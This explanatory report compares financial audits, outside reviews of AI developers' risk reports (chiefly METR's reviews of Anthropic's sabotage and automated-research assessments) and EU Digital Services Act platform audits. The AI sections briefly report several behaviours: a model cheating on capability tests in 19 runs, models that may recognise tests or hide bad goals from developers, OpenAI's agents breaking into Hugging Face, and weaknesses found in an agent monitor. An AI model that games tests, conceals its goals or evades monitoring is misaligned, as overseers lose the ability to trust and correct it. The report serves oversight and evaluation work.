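GAO also disclaimed an opinion on the government's long-term projections for social insurance, mainly because it was uncertain whether planned limits on the growth of Medicare costs would hold. Medicare, the health insurance programme mainly for older people, accounts for $60.4 trillion, or 68%, of the projected shortfall. GAO could not find out whether the limits would hold by asking for more records, because that depends on future decisions by politicians, doctors and patients.

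Individual agencies have done better than the government as a whole. Six of the 24 largest received clean opinions for fiscal 1996, and more than 20 did so each year from 2011 to 2020. The number fell to 15 for fiscal 2025.

The Department of Defense is the only one of the 24 that has never received a clean opinion. Noury (2025) reports in *Pentagon fails financial audit for 8th year in a row* that the department's auditors found 26 material weaknesses in fiscal 2025. The department had left a worldwide pool of spare parts for the F-35 fighter out of its accounts and could not provide reliable data on whether the parts existed or what they were worth.

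In November 2026 the department received its ninth disclaimer in a row, for fiscal 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026), its chief financial officer said that 14 of its 25 separately audited units had received clean opinions, up from 11. UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year* puts the number of clean opinions at 12, with more expected by February 2027. The department plans to replace the 25 opinions with eight, which will make its progress harder to follow from year to year.

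A disclaimer is not a finding of fraud, as IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers After Pentagon Fails Another* points out, but it does not rule out fraud either. Newspapers usually report the Pentagon's disclaimers as "failed" audits, and some readers will assume that someone has stolen the money.

The US defence department has received nine disclaimers in a row. A listed company with that record would almost certainly have lost its listing, but the administration is asking Congress for a record $1.5 trillion in defence spending. Congress has ordered the department to obtain a clean opinion by the end of 2028, but it can hardly stop funding the armed forces if the department misses the deadline.

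The audits have still done some good. GAO reports that parts of the department have found more than $16 billion of property, equipment and inventory that they had not been tracking. That figure comes from the department itself and is only about 0.3% of the assets it reports, but the discovery shows that an audit can lead to corrections even when the auditor cannot give an opinion. The Marine Corps has also received clean opinions on its own accounts since fiscal 2023.

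## What can outside reviewers of AI risk assessments see and say under voluntary arrangements?

A listed company needs an audit opinion, so its auditor has some power to insist on seeing records. Outside reviewers of AI risk assessments have mostly lacked that power. Except where the law requires an audit, the developer invites the reviewers in and negotiates what they may see and publish.

### Four kinds of access

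Specialists sort a reviewer's access into four types.

| Type | What the reviewer gets |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send the model requests and read its answers, as a customer can |
| Gray-box | A partial view of the model's inner workings as well, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word |
| White-box | The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the reviewer can study its internal calculations or retrain it |
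| Outside-the-box | Information about how the developer built, tested and protects the model, from documents, code, data and staff |

Reviewers can have outside-the-box access, which covers internal documents and staff, without having access to the model's weights. In the case of the developer worried about attacks on power grids, a reviewer with black-box access could repeat some of the developer's tests on the finished product. But the reviewer would need to read internal documents or talk to the people who wrote them to find out that the staff had left foreign intelligence services out of the threat model. Financial auditors also work mainly with documents and people, so outside-the-box access is the closest equivalent to the access they have.

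Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. When developers shared more, they typically used one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and they could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which compares AI companies' safety practices, had welcomed the growing number of evaluations but described external reviews as "far from independent".

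### The evidence METR received

The reviews that come closest to an audit opinion are by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it published reviews of three risk assessments that Anthropic had written. In each case, METR used evidence that the public could not see and published an overall conclusion.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first of these assessments. Anthropic wrote it as practice for obligations it might later take on under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A model might, for example, deliberately do poor work on safety research. Anthropic argued that the risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low.

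METR spent about two months on its review. As METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains, Anthropic gave it:

- the full report, including the passages that Anthropic planned to redact;
- a draft review by one of Anthropic's internal teams;
- sample data from tests of the model's behaviour;
- the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its danger thresholds.

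METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, such as that it had disclosed any unusual feature that would substantially affect the model's dangerous abilities. Managers sign a letter with similar confirmations for their auditor at the end of a company audit. To test Anthropic's answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence that the answers were accurate.

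One of the checklist questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. AI models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. This works less well if training has pressured the model to make its reasoning look good. Anthropic first told METR that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. A reviewer who had only the public version of the report would have had no reason to ask for those details.

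METR wanted to know how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Anthropic shared its estimates and partly explained how it made them, but METR could not directly verify the figures.

METR had narrower evidence for its review of a second sabotage report, on the newer Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the unredacted report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The review took about three weeks. The third review, in May 2026, covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, about the danger that AI could automate scientific research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic added a private document with the questions from a staff survey and some results of its monitoring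 for faster AI research. Neither 2026 review lists staff interviews.

None of these lists includes the model's weights. METR had mostly outside-the-box access, and it also ran its own tests of how long a software task each model could complete.

### Control over publication

METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic read each review before publication. In October 2025 the two sides had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes. For the two reviews in 2026, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR said the process was still a pilot and that it hoped to limit Anthropic's future control to redactions.

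Anthropic did not use the veto. In March METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about changes in training between two models, and in May it reported no redactions. A veto would have been hard to hide, because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the reports. The possibility of a veto could still have influenced METR, since a reviewer may soften its criticism to make sure it can publish. The May review is blunt enough to suggest that METR did not soften that one.

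Anthropic also asked METR to comment on the passages Anthropic had cut from its sabotage reports. METR considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were accurate, whether the public interest outweighed those reasons, and whether the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with the reports.

Anthropic redacted five passages from the report on Opus 4.6, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR accepted all five on balance, but thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside. Financial auditors rarely need to review redactions, because companies publish their audited accounts in full. Such a review is valuable for AI because readers otherwise can't tell whether the developer removed trade secrets or something embarrassing.

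The automated-research section contained no redactions for METR to judge, but Anthropic had relied heavily on evidence that it summarised rather than published. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence private.

### Who paid for the reviews

Anthropic did not pay for the reviews. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessment work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. Foundations and individual donors provide most of its money, and in August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

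This removes the conflict of interest that Enron's auditor had, but METR still depends on developers in other ways. They give it free use of their models, which it needs for research as well as evaluations. A developer that disliked a review could withdraw that access and decline to invite METR back. METR has some protection because it works with several companies. METR's *Featured Research* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as earlier partners in pilot risk assessments, alongside Anthropic.

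### The verdicts as audit opinions

METR grades each issue it finds as minor, significant or critical. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not change the main conclusion. A critical issue would make METR disagree with that conclusion. METR found no critical issues in the three reviews. It does not use the four audit opinions, so matching them to its verdicts takes some judgment.

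The October 2025 review most resembles a clean opinion. METR agreed that "catastrophic sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is low" and considered the evidence rigorous enough to support that conclusion. METR still had three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft. It worried most that the model might recognise tests, or have bad motives, without showing this in its written reasoning.

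These reservations are rather like critical audit matters, but METR wrote that its main disagreement had slightly reduced its confidence, which an auditor could not say in a critical audit matter. A strict auditor might also have qualified the opinion over the computing estimates, which METR considered material to its assessment but could not verify.

The March 2026 review is closer to a qualified opinion. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but called several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It had two main objections:

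- Anthropic had not studied closely enough whether the model could tell that it was being tested, so good behaviour in the tests proved less than Anthropic thought.
- Anthropic had little evidence to put an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR marked itself "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four key claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR's doubts had grown when it measured the models' abilities and caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for the previous model, Opus 4.5, though it had not checked both models in the same way. An auditor in this position would accept the accounts "except for the possible effects" of what it could not establish.

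The May 2026 review is the hardest to classify. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR agreed, but added that "the evidence presented in the report is inadequate to establish this". In its summary of the review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

Most of that evidence came from the same survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which is hardly very low.

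Five people had chosen higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also worried that employees might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation, although it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. METR had seen only summaries of those exchanges.

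METR also objected more broadly that Anthropic's argument tried to rule out only full automation of AI research. AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its overall direction, and that might be dangerous even without full automation.

METR reached its own conclusion from evidence outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. By the standards of financial audit, METR's verdict was equivalent to a clean opinion, because auditors can also use outside evidence. For example, if a company guessed its cash balance and the bank confirmed the figure, the auditor could give the accounts a clean opinion.

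But a risk assessment is supposed to contain the evidence for its conclusion, and METR rejected the main argument of this one. Its review of the section as a whole was therefore closer to an adverse opinion. The closest case in company auditing is Norbridge Tools, the fictional manufacturer that received a clean opinion on its accounts and an adverse one on its controls.

METR wrote "Agree" beside Anthropic's main conclusion in the summary tables of all three reviews. The supporting evidence had weakened by May 2026, but readers have to go beyond the tables to learn by how much. Auditors use standard opinions partly to make such differences visible at once.

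METR's positive wording also sounds stronger than accounting standards would allow for the procedures it used. An accountant who had mostly read documents and asked questions would normally give only limited assurance. METR's own tests partly justify the stronger wording, but they measure what a model can do, so they cannot establish all the claims about its motives.

Shareholders almost never learn which errors a financial auditor found and the managers corrected, but METR was more open about corrections. When Anthropic revised its report on Opus 4.6 in response to a draft review, METR published a list of the criticisms it had dropped, two of them significant. In May, METR published one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed Anthropic would correct the survey result.

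All of the 2026 work came after the public had begun using Opus 4.6. In March METR wrote that it would have been less confident without those weeks of use, which had passed without a major incident. A reviewer working before a model's release would not have such evidence. By the May review, Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which METR's conclusions did not cover.

### Reviews since May 2026

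Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. METR says it reviewed the report's section on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) on 20 October and the section on automated research on 5 November. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, took on the review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal body set up to help keep the company to its public mission, can also request an outside review. The blogger Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report, and thought it should at least do so next time. A request from the trust would carry more weight than one from the managers who wrote the report, much as independent directors are better placed than the finance director to hire an auditor.

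METR has not published a comparable review of another developer's risk report. Its closest work has been for OpenAI. In October 2025 it summarised its advice on OpenAI's experiments to assess the dangers of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. In August 2026 it reported on how OpenAI's agents came to break into the AI company Hugging Face. That October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published the results of a three-week test that found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. These projects examined a set of experiments, an incident and a safeguard, so none led to an opinion on OpenAI's overall judgment of risk.

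### What Anthropic did about its September promise

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment of its models and safety practices. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Because the pledge allows either, a company can apparently keep it without hiring anyone who works to the standard of an audit.

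Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and use of internal systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes as follows.

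| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

METR is at the third level, so Anthropic has given up the veto it held over METR's reviews earlier in the year. If METR objects to a redaction, it can say so publicly without revealing the hidden text. SecureBio is at the first level and still needs permission to publish, although Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

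Press accounts differ on the limits to METR's access. NDTV reports that METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' technical design (architecture). CNA reports instead that Anthropic can redact such material from METR's publications, and mentions only certain details of the architecture. The difference matters because METR can judge whether a redaction is fair only if it has seen the redacted text. British law also lets companies withhold privileged material from their auditors, so that exclusion has a precedent in financial audit.

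Anthropic's earlier position seems to have been more restrictive. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. METR responded with its own proposals, including private interviews with staff and prompt publication. According to NDTV, someone familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

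Anthropic says that evaluators should be independent and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but it still chooses its own evaluators. The Gujarat experiment changed both who paid the auditors and who chose them. METR's funding addresses only the problem of who pays.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

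- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish findings.

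OpenAI says it will give assessors internal resources based on what each evaluation needs, which may include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and discussions with staff. This could give them considerable outside-the-box access, but each organisation has a defined task, and none of the four tasks is to review OpenAI's overall risk assessment.

More is known about the terms for Apollo, which plans to place six specialists inside OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, drawing on a TechCrunch report, gives these limits:

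- Apollo can examine only agreed claims, particular models and set periods.
- OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names.
- OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property.
- Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence that it publishes in support.

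OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data merely because it might look bad. This promise is useful, but a document can be both embarrassing and commercially sensitive, and Apollo may be unable to tell which reason led OpenAI to withhold it. A British auditor, by contrast, would not have to accept the company's judgment on what to hand over.

The limit on published evidence would matter less if someone else could check Apollo's work. Financial auditors publish little of their evidence too, but PCAOB inspectors can read their working papers. Apollo has no such inspector, so readers would have to take some of its conclusions on trust.

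Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four choices and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced. But he argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company might be retreating from it. He hoped the pilot would lead to something closer to the original promise. OpenAI has described the agreements as a first phase and says longer-term embedded work will follow.

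### What a developer can withdraw

Developers can drop most of these promises whenever they choose. Anthropic writes the Responsible Scaling Policy and can change it, including any provisions on external review. The September pledges were public statements, and the White House accord is voluntary. A company that abandoned any of them would mainly risk damage to its reputation and perhaps a stronger push for legislation.

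A signed agreement is firmer, because the evaluator could object to a breach while the contract lasts. The developer can still decline to renew it, offer narrower terms next time or choose another evaluator. Anthropic moved from a veto to contestable redactions in only a few months, and it could reverse the change just as quickly in its next contract.

A developer cannot take back a published review, and would find it awkward to drop an evaluator whose involvement it had advertised. A US-listed company must promptly announce its auditor's departure. If a developer ended a voluntary arrangement, the public might have to rely on the developer or the evaluator to disclose it, and the evaluator might still be bound by a nondisclosure agreement.

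## What happened when auditors graded large online platforms on their risk assessments?

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic invited it. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes outside review mandatory for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. They must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and pay an outside auditor to check, among other things, whether they did this properly. The first audit reports came out in late 2024, and two more rounds have followed.

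Article 34 of the act requires platforms to assess systemic risks, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to children, public health, elections and fundamental rights. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. A platform that breaks the act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*). Like a frontier developer, a platform has to judge the dangers of its own product, largely from evidence that outsiders cannot see. The DSA audits are therefore the closest thing so far to a large trial of auditing AI risk assessments.

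### What Article 37 requires

Article 37 requires an audit at least once a year, at the platform's expense. The auditor does not have to be an accountant, but must have proven expertise in risk management and enough technical skill to examine the service. The platform chooses the auditor, within three limits:

- the auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit;
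- it may not audit the same platform under the act for more than ten years in a row;
- its fee may not depend on the result.

The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer its questions, and not obstruct or unduly influence the audit. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) also lets the auditor ask for more information at any time and extends its access to staff, contractors, algorithms and testing environments. This access is about as broad as a British company auditor's right to records and explanations, and much broader than anything a reviewer of AI risk assessments can demand.

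The auditor must also attach its contract with the platform to the audit report, so readers can see its terms. But the platform itself must check that its auditor is qualified and independent, and neither Article 37 nor the delegated regulation creates a body like the PCAOB to inspect auditors' work.

According to Article 37 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". For either of the last two opinions, the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report that says what it will do about each recommendation or justifies doing something else.

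### How one failure decides the overall opinion

The auditor first reaches a conclusion on each of the platform's duties, which range from assessing systemic risks to confirming that a user's complaint has arrived. Under the delegated regulation, it uses the same three grades:

| Conclusion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied with the duty |
| Positive with comments | The platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or suggests improvements that do not change the conclusion |
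| Negative | The platform did not comply |

Auditors must have reasonable assurance for each conclusion, as in a financial audit. An auditor that cannot reach it must explain why, and in practice gives no conclusion.

The auditor also sets a materiality threshold for each duty, as either a number or a description. It might tolerate one missing complaint receipt in a thousand but not one in twenty. For a risk assessment, it would have to describe what kind of omission would matter.

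The overall opinion is positive only if every conclusion is positive, and a single negative conclusion makes it negative, however minor the duty. A platform that sent receipts late would get the same overall opinion as one that had never assessed its risks. Financial auditors also give an adverse opinion on internal controls if they find one material weakness, but a material weakness is serious by definition.

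Google has complained about the effect of this rule. In its response to the second round of audits, Google points out that Ernst & Young found its five services compliant with 331 of 352 audited duties, or 94%, but all five still received negative overall opinions.

The three grades do not include a qualified opinion, but Ernst & Young has partly reintroduced one. In its audit of the Google Play app store, published by Google (2025), it grades partial compliance as "negative – except for". This grade shows that the failure was limited, although it still counts as negative in the overall opinion.

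### Results of the three rounds

KPMG, which audits some of the platforms, has compared the published reports of all the auditors. The table uses the counts in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which gives the 2024 results only as percentages.

| Overall opinion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | 0 | 1 |
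| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Reports | 19 | 23 |

In 2024, only Wikipedia's audit report had no negative conclusions. A year later, Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions of any platform. The adult site Stripchat received the only fully positive opinion in 2025, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. Temu and the adult site XNXX were due to publish their first audit reports that year but had not done so by December.

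Auditors' conclusions on individual duties were much more favorable than their overall opinions suggest. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, while the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%.

Three of the Big Four accounting firms (Ernst & Young, Deloitte and KPMG) carried out 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). Ernst & Young audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X, formerly Twitter, hired the business consultancy FTI Consulting. Only X and the Chinese marketplace AliExpress changed auditors for the second round.

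Platforms began publishing the third round in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the main findings on 1 December, but some reports were still missing then, so there is no full count of opinions for that year.

### Conclusions on the risk assessments

Auditors were more hesitant about risk assessments than about most other duties. KPMG gives these results for 2025:

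| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how the platform's own systems affect those risks, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents, Article 34(3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

By contrast, 43% of platforms received a negative conclusion on Article 16(5), which requires them to promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. An auditor can check this by comparing the date of a report with the date of the reply, but has no similar test for whether a platform has understood its effect on elections.

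Many of the comments were about paperwork. A platform must assess the risks of an important new feature before launching it, and in 2024 auditors told AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search to write clearer policies on when to do so. Albert notes that the auditors did not name a feature that should have had such an assessment. To name one, they would have needed their own view of how much risk makes an assessment necessary.

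Auditors mostly did not say whether a platform had found the right risks. For YouTube, Ernst & Young inspected the scores and thresholds that Google used to rate each risk, but Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, could not tell whether the firm had questioned those scores and thresholds or formed its own view of the risks. Ernst & Young also stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports.

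The delegated regulation partly explains this caution. It requires auditors to judge whether a platform identified its risks appropriately, but most of its detailed questions are about the process the platform used. It requires auditors to test algorithms only if they have reasonable doubts or think tests are necessary. Holznagel counters that researchers, journalists and whistleblowers had given auditors plenty of reasons for such doubts about recommender systems.

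A platform's grades may improve without its risk assessments getting better. KPMG concluded that platforms' methods had matured by 2025. Liberties, a civil liberties group, compared the first two sets of risk reports and found "no meaningful evolution" in how platforms dealt with threats to elections and public debate. Both findings could be right, because a company can improve its procedures and documents without changing what it says about the risks.

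### Why auditors declined to conclude

In 2024 auditors gave no conclusion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had met their main risk duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, was already investigating all four platforms. Ernst & Young left out 14 of the act's provisions in its Facebook audit, and KPMG left out six in its TikTok audit.

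Ernst & Young explained that the Commission might hold "potentially significant contrary evidence" that the auditor had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include Ernst & Young, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised auditors to withhold judgment in many such cases. Albert suspects that the auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

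Holznagel argues that nothing in Article 37 lets an auditor skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it. Ernst & Young reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so lack of access was not the problem. Under the delegated regulation, outside signs of trouble give an auditor grounds for doubt and therefore for more testing. Holznagel counts an investigation as one of those signs, so on his reading an auditor should test more when the Commission opens a case.

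The auditors' argument has some basis in financial audit, where an auditor may disclaim an opinion when another party holds essential evidence, as with Norbridge's foreign parts maker. But most of the evidence about how Facebook assessed its risks must have been inside Facebook. A financial auditor can also give an opinion on a company with a pending lawsuit without waiting for the ruling or seeing the other side's files.

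In 2026, auditors were still declining to give conclusions on some subjects. KPMG gave none on TikTok's protection of minors, its transparency duties or its tools for reporting illegal content, because regulators in Brussels or Dublin were investigating them. Deloitte excluded seven areas from its audit of the Chinese marketplace Shein for the same reason. As a result, the public gets no independent opinion on the subjects that worry regulators most, possibly for years if a platform appeals the Commission's decision.

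### X and its two auditors

FTI Consulting, which audited X, was the only auditor in the first round to give a negative conclusion on risk assessment or mitigation. The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its risk duties, but FTI still reached conclusions on those duties in its report on X, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024).

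FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X told FTI that it had assessed its data risks separately, but did not provide that assessment. FTI could not verify that X's supporting documents existed, so it gave no conclusion on whether X had kept them.

X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had listed the policy only as a way to reduce risk, but FTI expected X to also consider that leaving the posts up might increase it. An outside reviewer might find a similar gap in the reasoning behind an AI developer's threat model.

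In its implementation report, X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the risk that the Commission would disagree with FTI. The last concern was reasonable because X might have had to change its methods twice. But X could have produced the missing document, or written down the drawbacks of its moderation policy, whatever the Commission later decided.

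X then replaced FTI with BDO. BDO's audit, published by X (2025), covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO followed the industry group's advice and gave no conclusion on duties under investigation, so readers could not tell from the audit whether X had fixed the problems FTI found.

Albert sees X's change of auditors as an attempt to reset the process. It resembles opinion shopping, although X may have had other reasons. A new auditor is not always more lenient. In 2024, KPMG declined to conclude on AliExpress's main risk duties. By 2026, AliExpress's auditor was FTI, which reported that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products were effective enough.

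According to KPMG, BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations, even though none of BDO's conclusions on individual duties was negative. Under the delegated regulation, an overall opinion is negative only if at least one of those conclusions is. Facebook and Instagram were in a similar position, and their auditor gave no overall opinion.

### Platforms that set their own benchmarks

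Much of the DSA uses words such as "timely", "frequently" and "proportionate", which someone has to define before an auditor can check compliance. Under the delegated regulation, auditors are to base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform itself uses.

Facebook, for example, defined a "timely" response to certain complaints as one within 72 hours. It treated users as "frequently" posting illegal content once they had broken the rules seven times in a year, and then blocked them for 24 hours. Holznagel thinks the second benchmark is surprisingly lenient. Under its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, Ernst & Young would not give legal interpretations, and Holznagel found no case in which the firm had rejected Meta's definition of a duty.

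An auditor who does not interpret the law can miss a breach. For example, platforms must offer users a feed that is not based on profiling. Campaigners complained that Facebook's version did not stay switched on, which makes it a poor alternative, but Ernst & Young's audit did not mention this as a problem.

Holznagel argues that the act itself is the standard, and that auditors must say what it requires even if they sometimes disagree with one another. The delegated regulation gives the auditors a better defence than he acknowledges. If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about it, the conclusion under the regulation is "positive with comments", not negative. The Commission therefore bears part of the blame for audits that hold platforms to their own standards.

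Industry had wanted auditors to have this latitude. While the Commission was drafting the regulation, CCIA Europe (2023), a trade association for technology companies, urged it to rely on existing auditing practices and keep the process flexible. But existing practice in financial audit depends on detailed accounting standards that the audited company did not write.

Official guidance can fill some of the gap. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies compared their measures with them in the 2026 reports. Pornhub again refused to check ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push users towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. This shows that auditors can make substantive judgments when they choose to.

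### Payment and secrecy

Platforms choose and pay their auditors, and Albert asks whether "audit capture" has already happened. The many negative conclusions on complaint handling suggest that auditors are willing to report a clear failure even when the client will dislike it. The risk is greater with vague duties, because an auditor who wants to keep a client can give a lenient conclusion without saying anything plainly false.

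Another complaint is that the public cannot see enough of the evidence. A platform may remove confidential or sensitive information from the published report, although regulators receive the full version. This compromise is reasonable for details that could help someone attack the service.

Besides redaction, readers have to contend with vague descriptions of the audits. Albert says researchers have consistently struggled to work out auditors' methods and evidence from them. In one test of Facebook's system for reporting illegal content, Ernst & Young wrote that it had "inspected a submission" and confirmed that the sender received a receipt. The firm did not say which devices, accounts or types of report it tried. Holznagel would like auditors to send large numbers of reports of illegal content themselves and measure what the platform does with them.

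The public now knows some things it did not know before, such as Facebook's seven-violation benchmark, but the European Commission had promised more. In its explanation of the audit rules, it promised a "step-change" in transparency and a basis for comparing platforms. Scott and Jahangir say comparison has become harder because several companies have changed how they score risks. Meta has also merged its risk reports for Facebook and Instagram, cutting their length by 45%.

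### Has the Commission relied on an audit?

The Commission may consider audit results, but no published account of its major DSA cases shows that an audit decided the outcome of any of them. Albert writes that the Commission's enforcement decisions rest on its own legal findings, though audits can add to the factual background. Officials may use the audits more in private, for example to decide what to investigate.

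The Commission also gathers evidence through formal requests for information. By January 2026 it had sent platforms 58 of these, according to KPMG, and more of them concerned risk assessment and mitigation than any other subject. Its first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaching transparency duties. It had not yet decided whether X had broken its risk duties, on which FTI had reached negative conclusions.

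The Commission has since begun to penalise poor risk assessments. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) describes the main cases and mentions no role for auditors. The Commission fined Temu €200 million after finding that its assessment relied on general information about online shopping and did not examine the risks of Temu's own service. Temu had not published an audit report by the end of 2025.

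In preliminary findings against Meta, the Commission called the company's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary". Ernst & Young had given the Commission little to rely on, because in 2024 it reached no conclusion on whether Facebook or Instagram had met their main risk duties.

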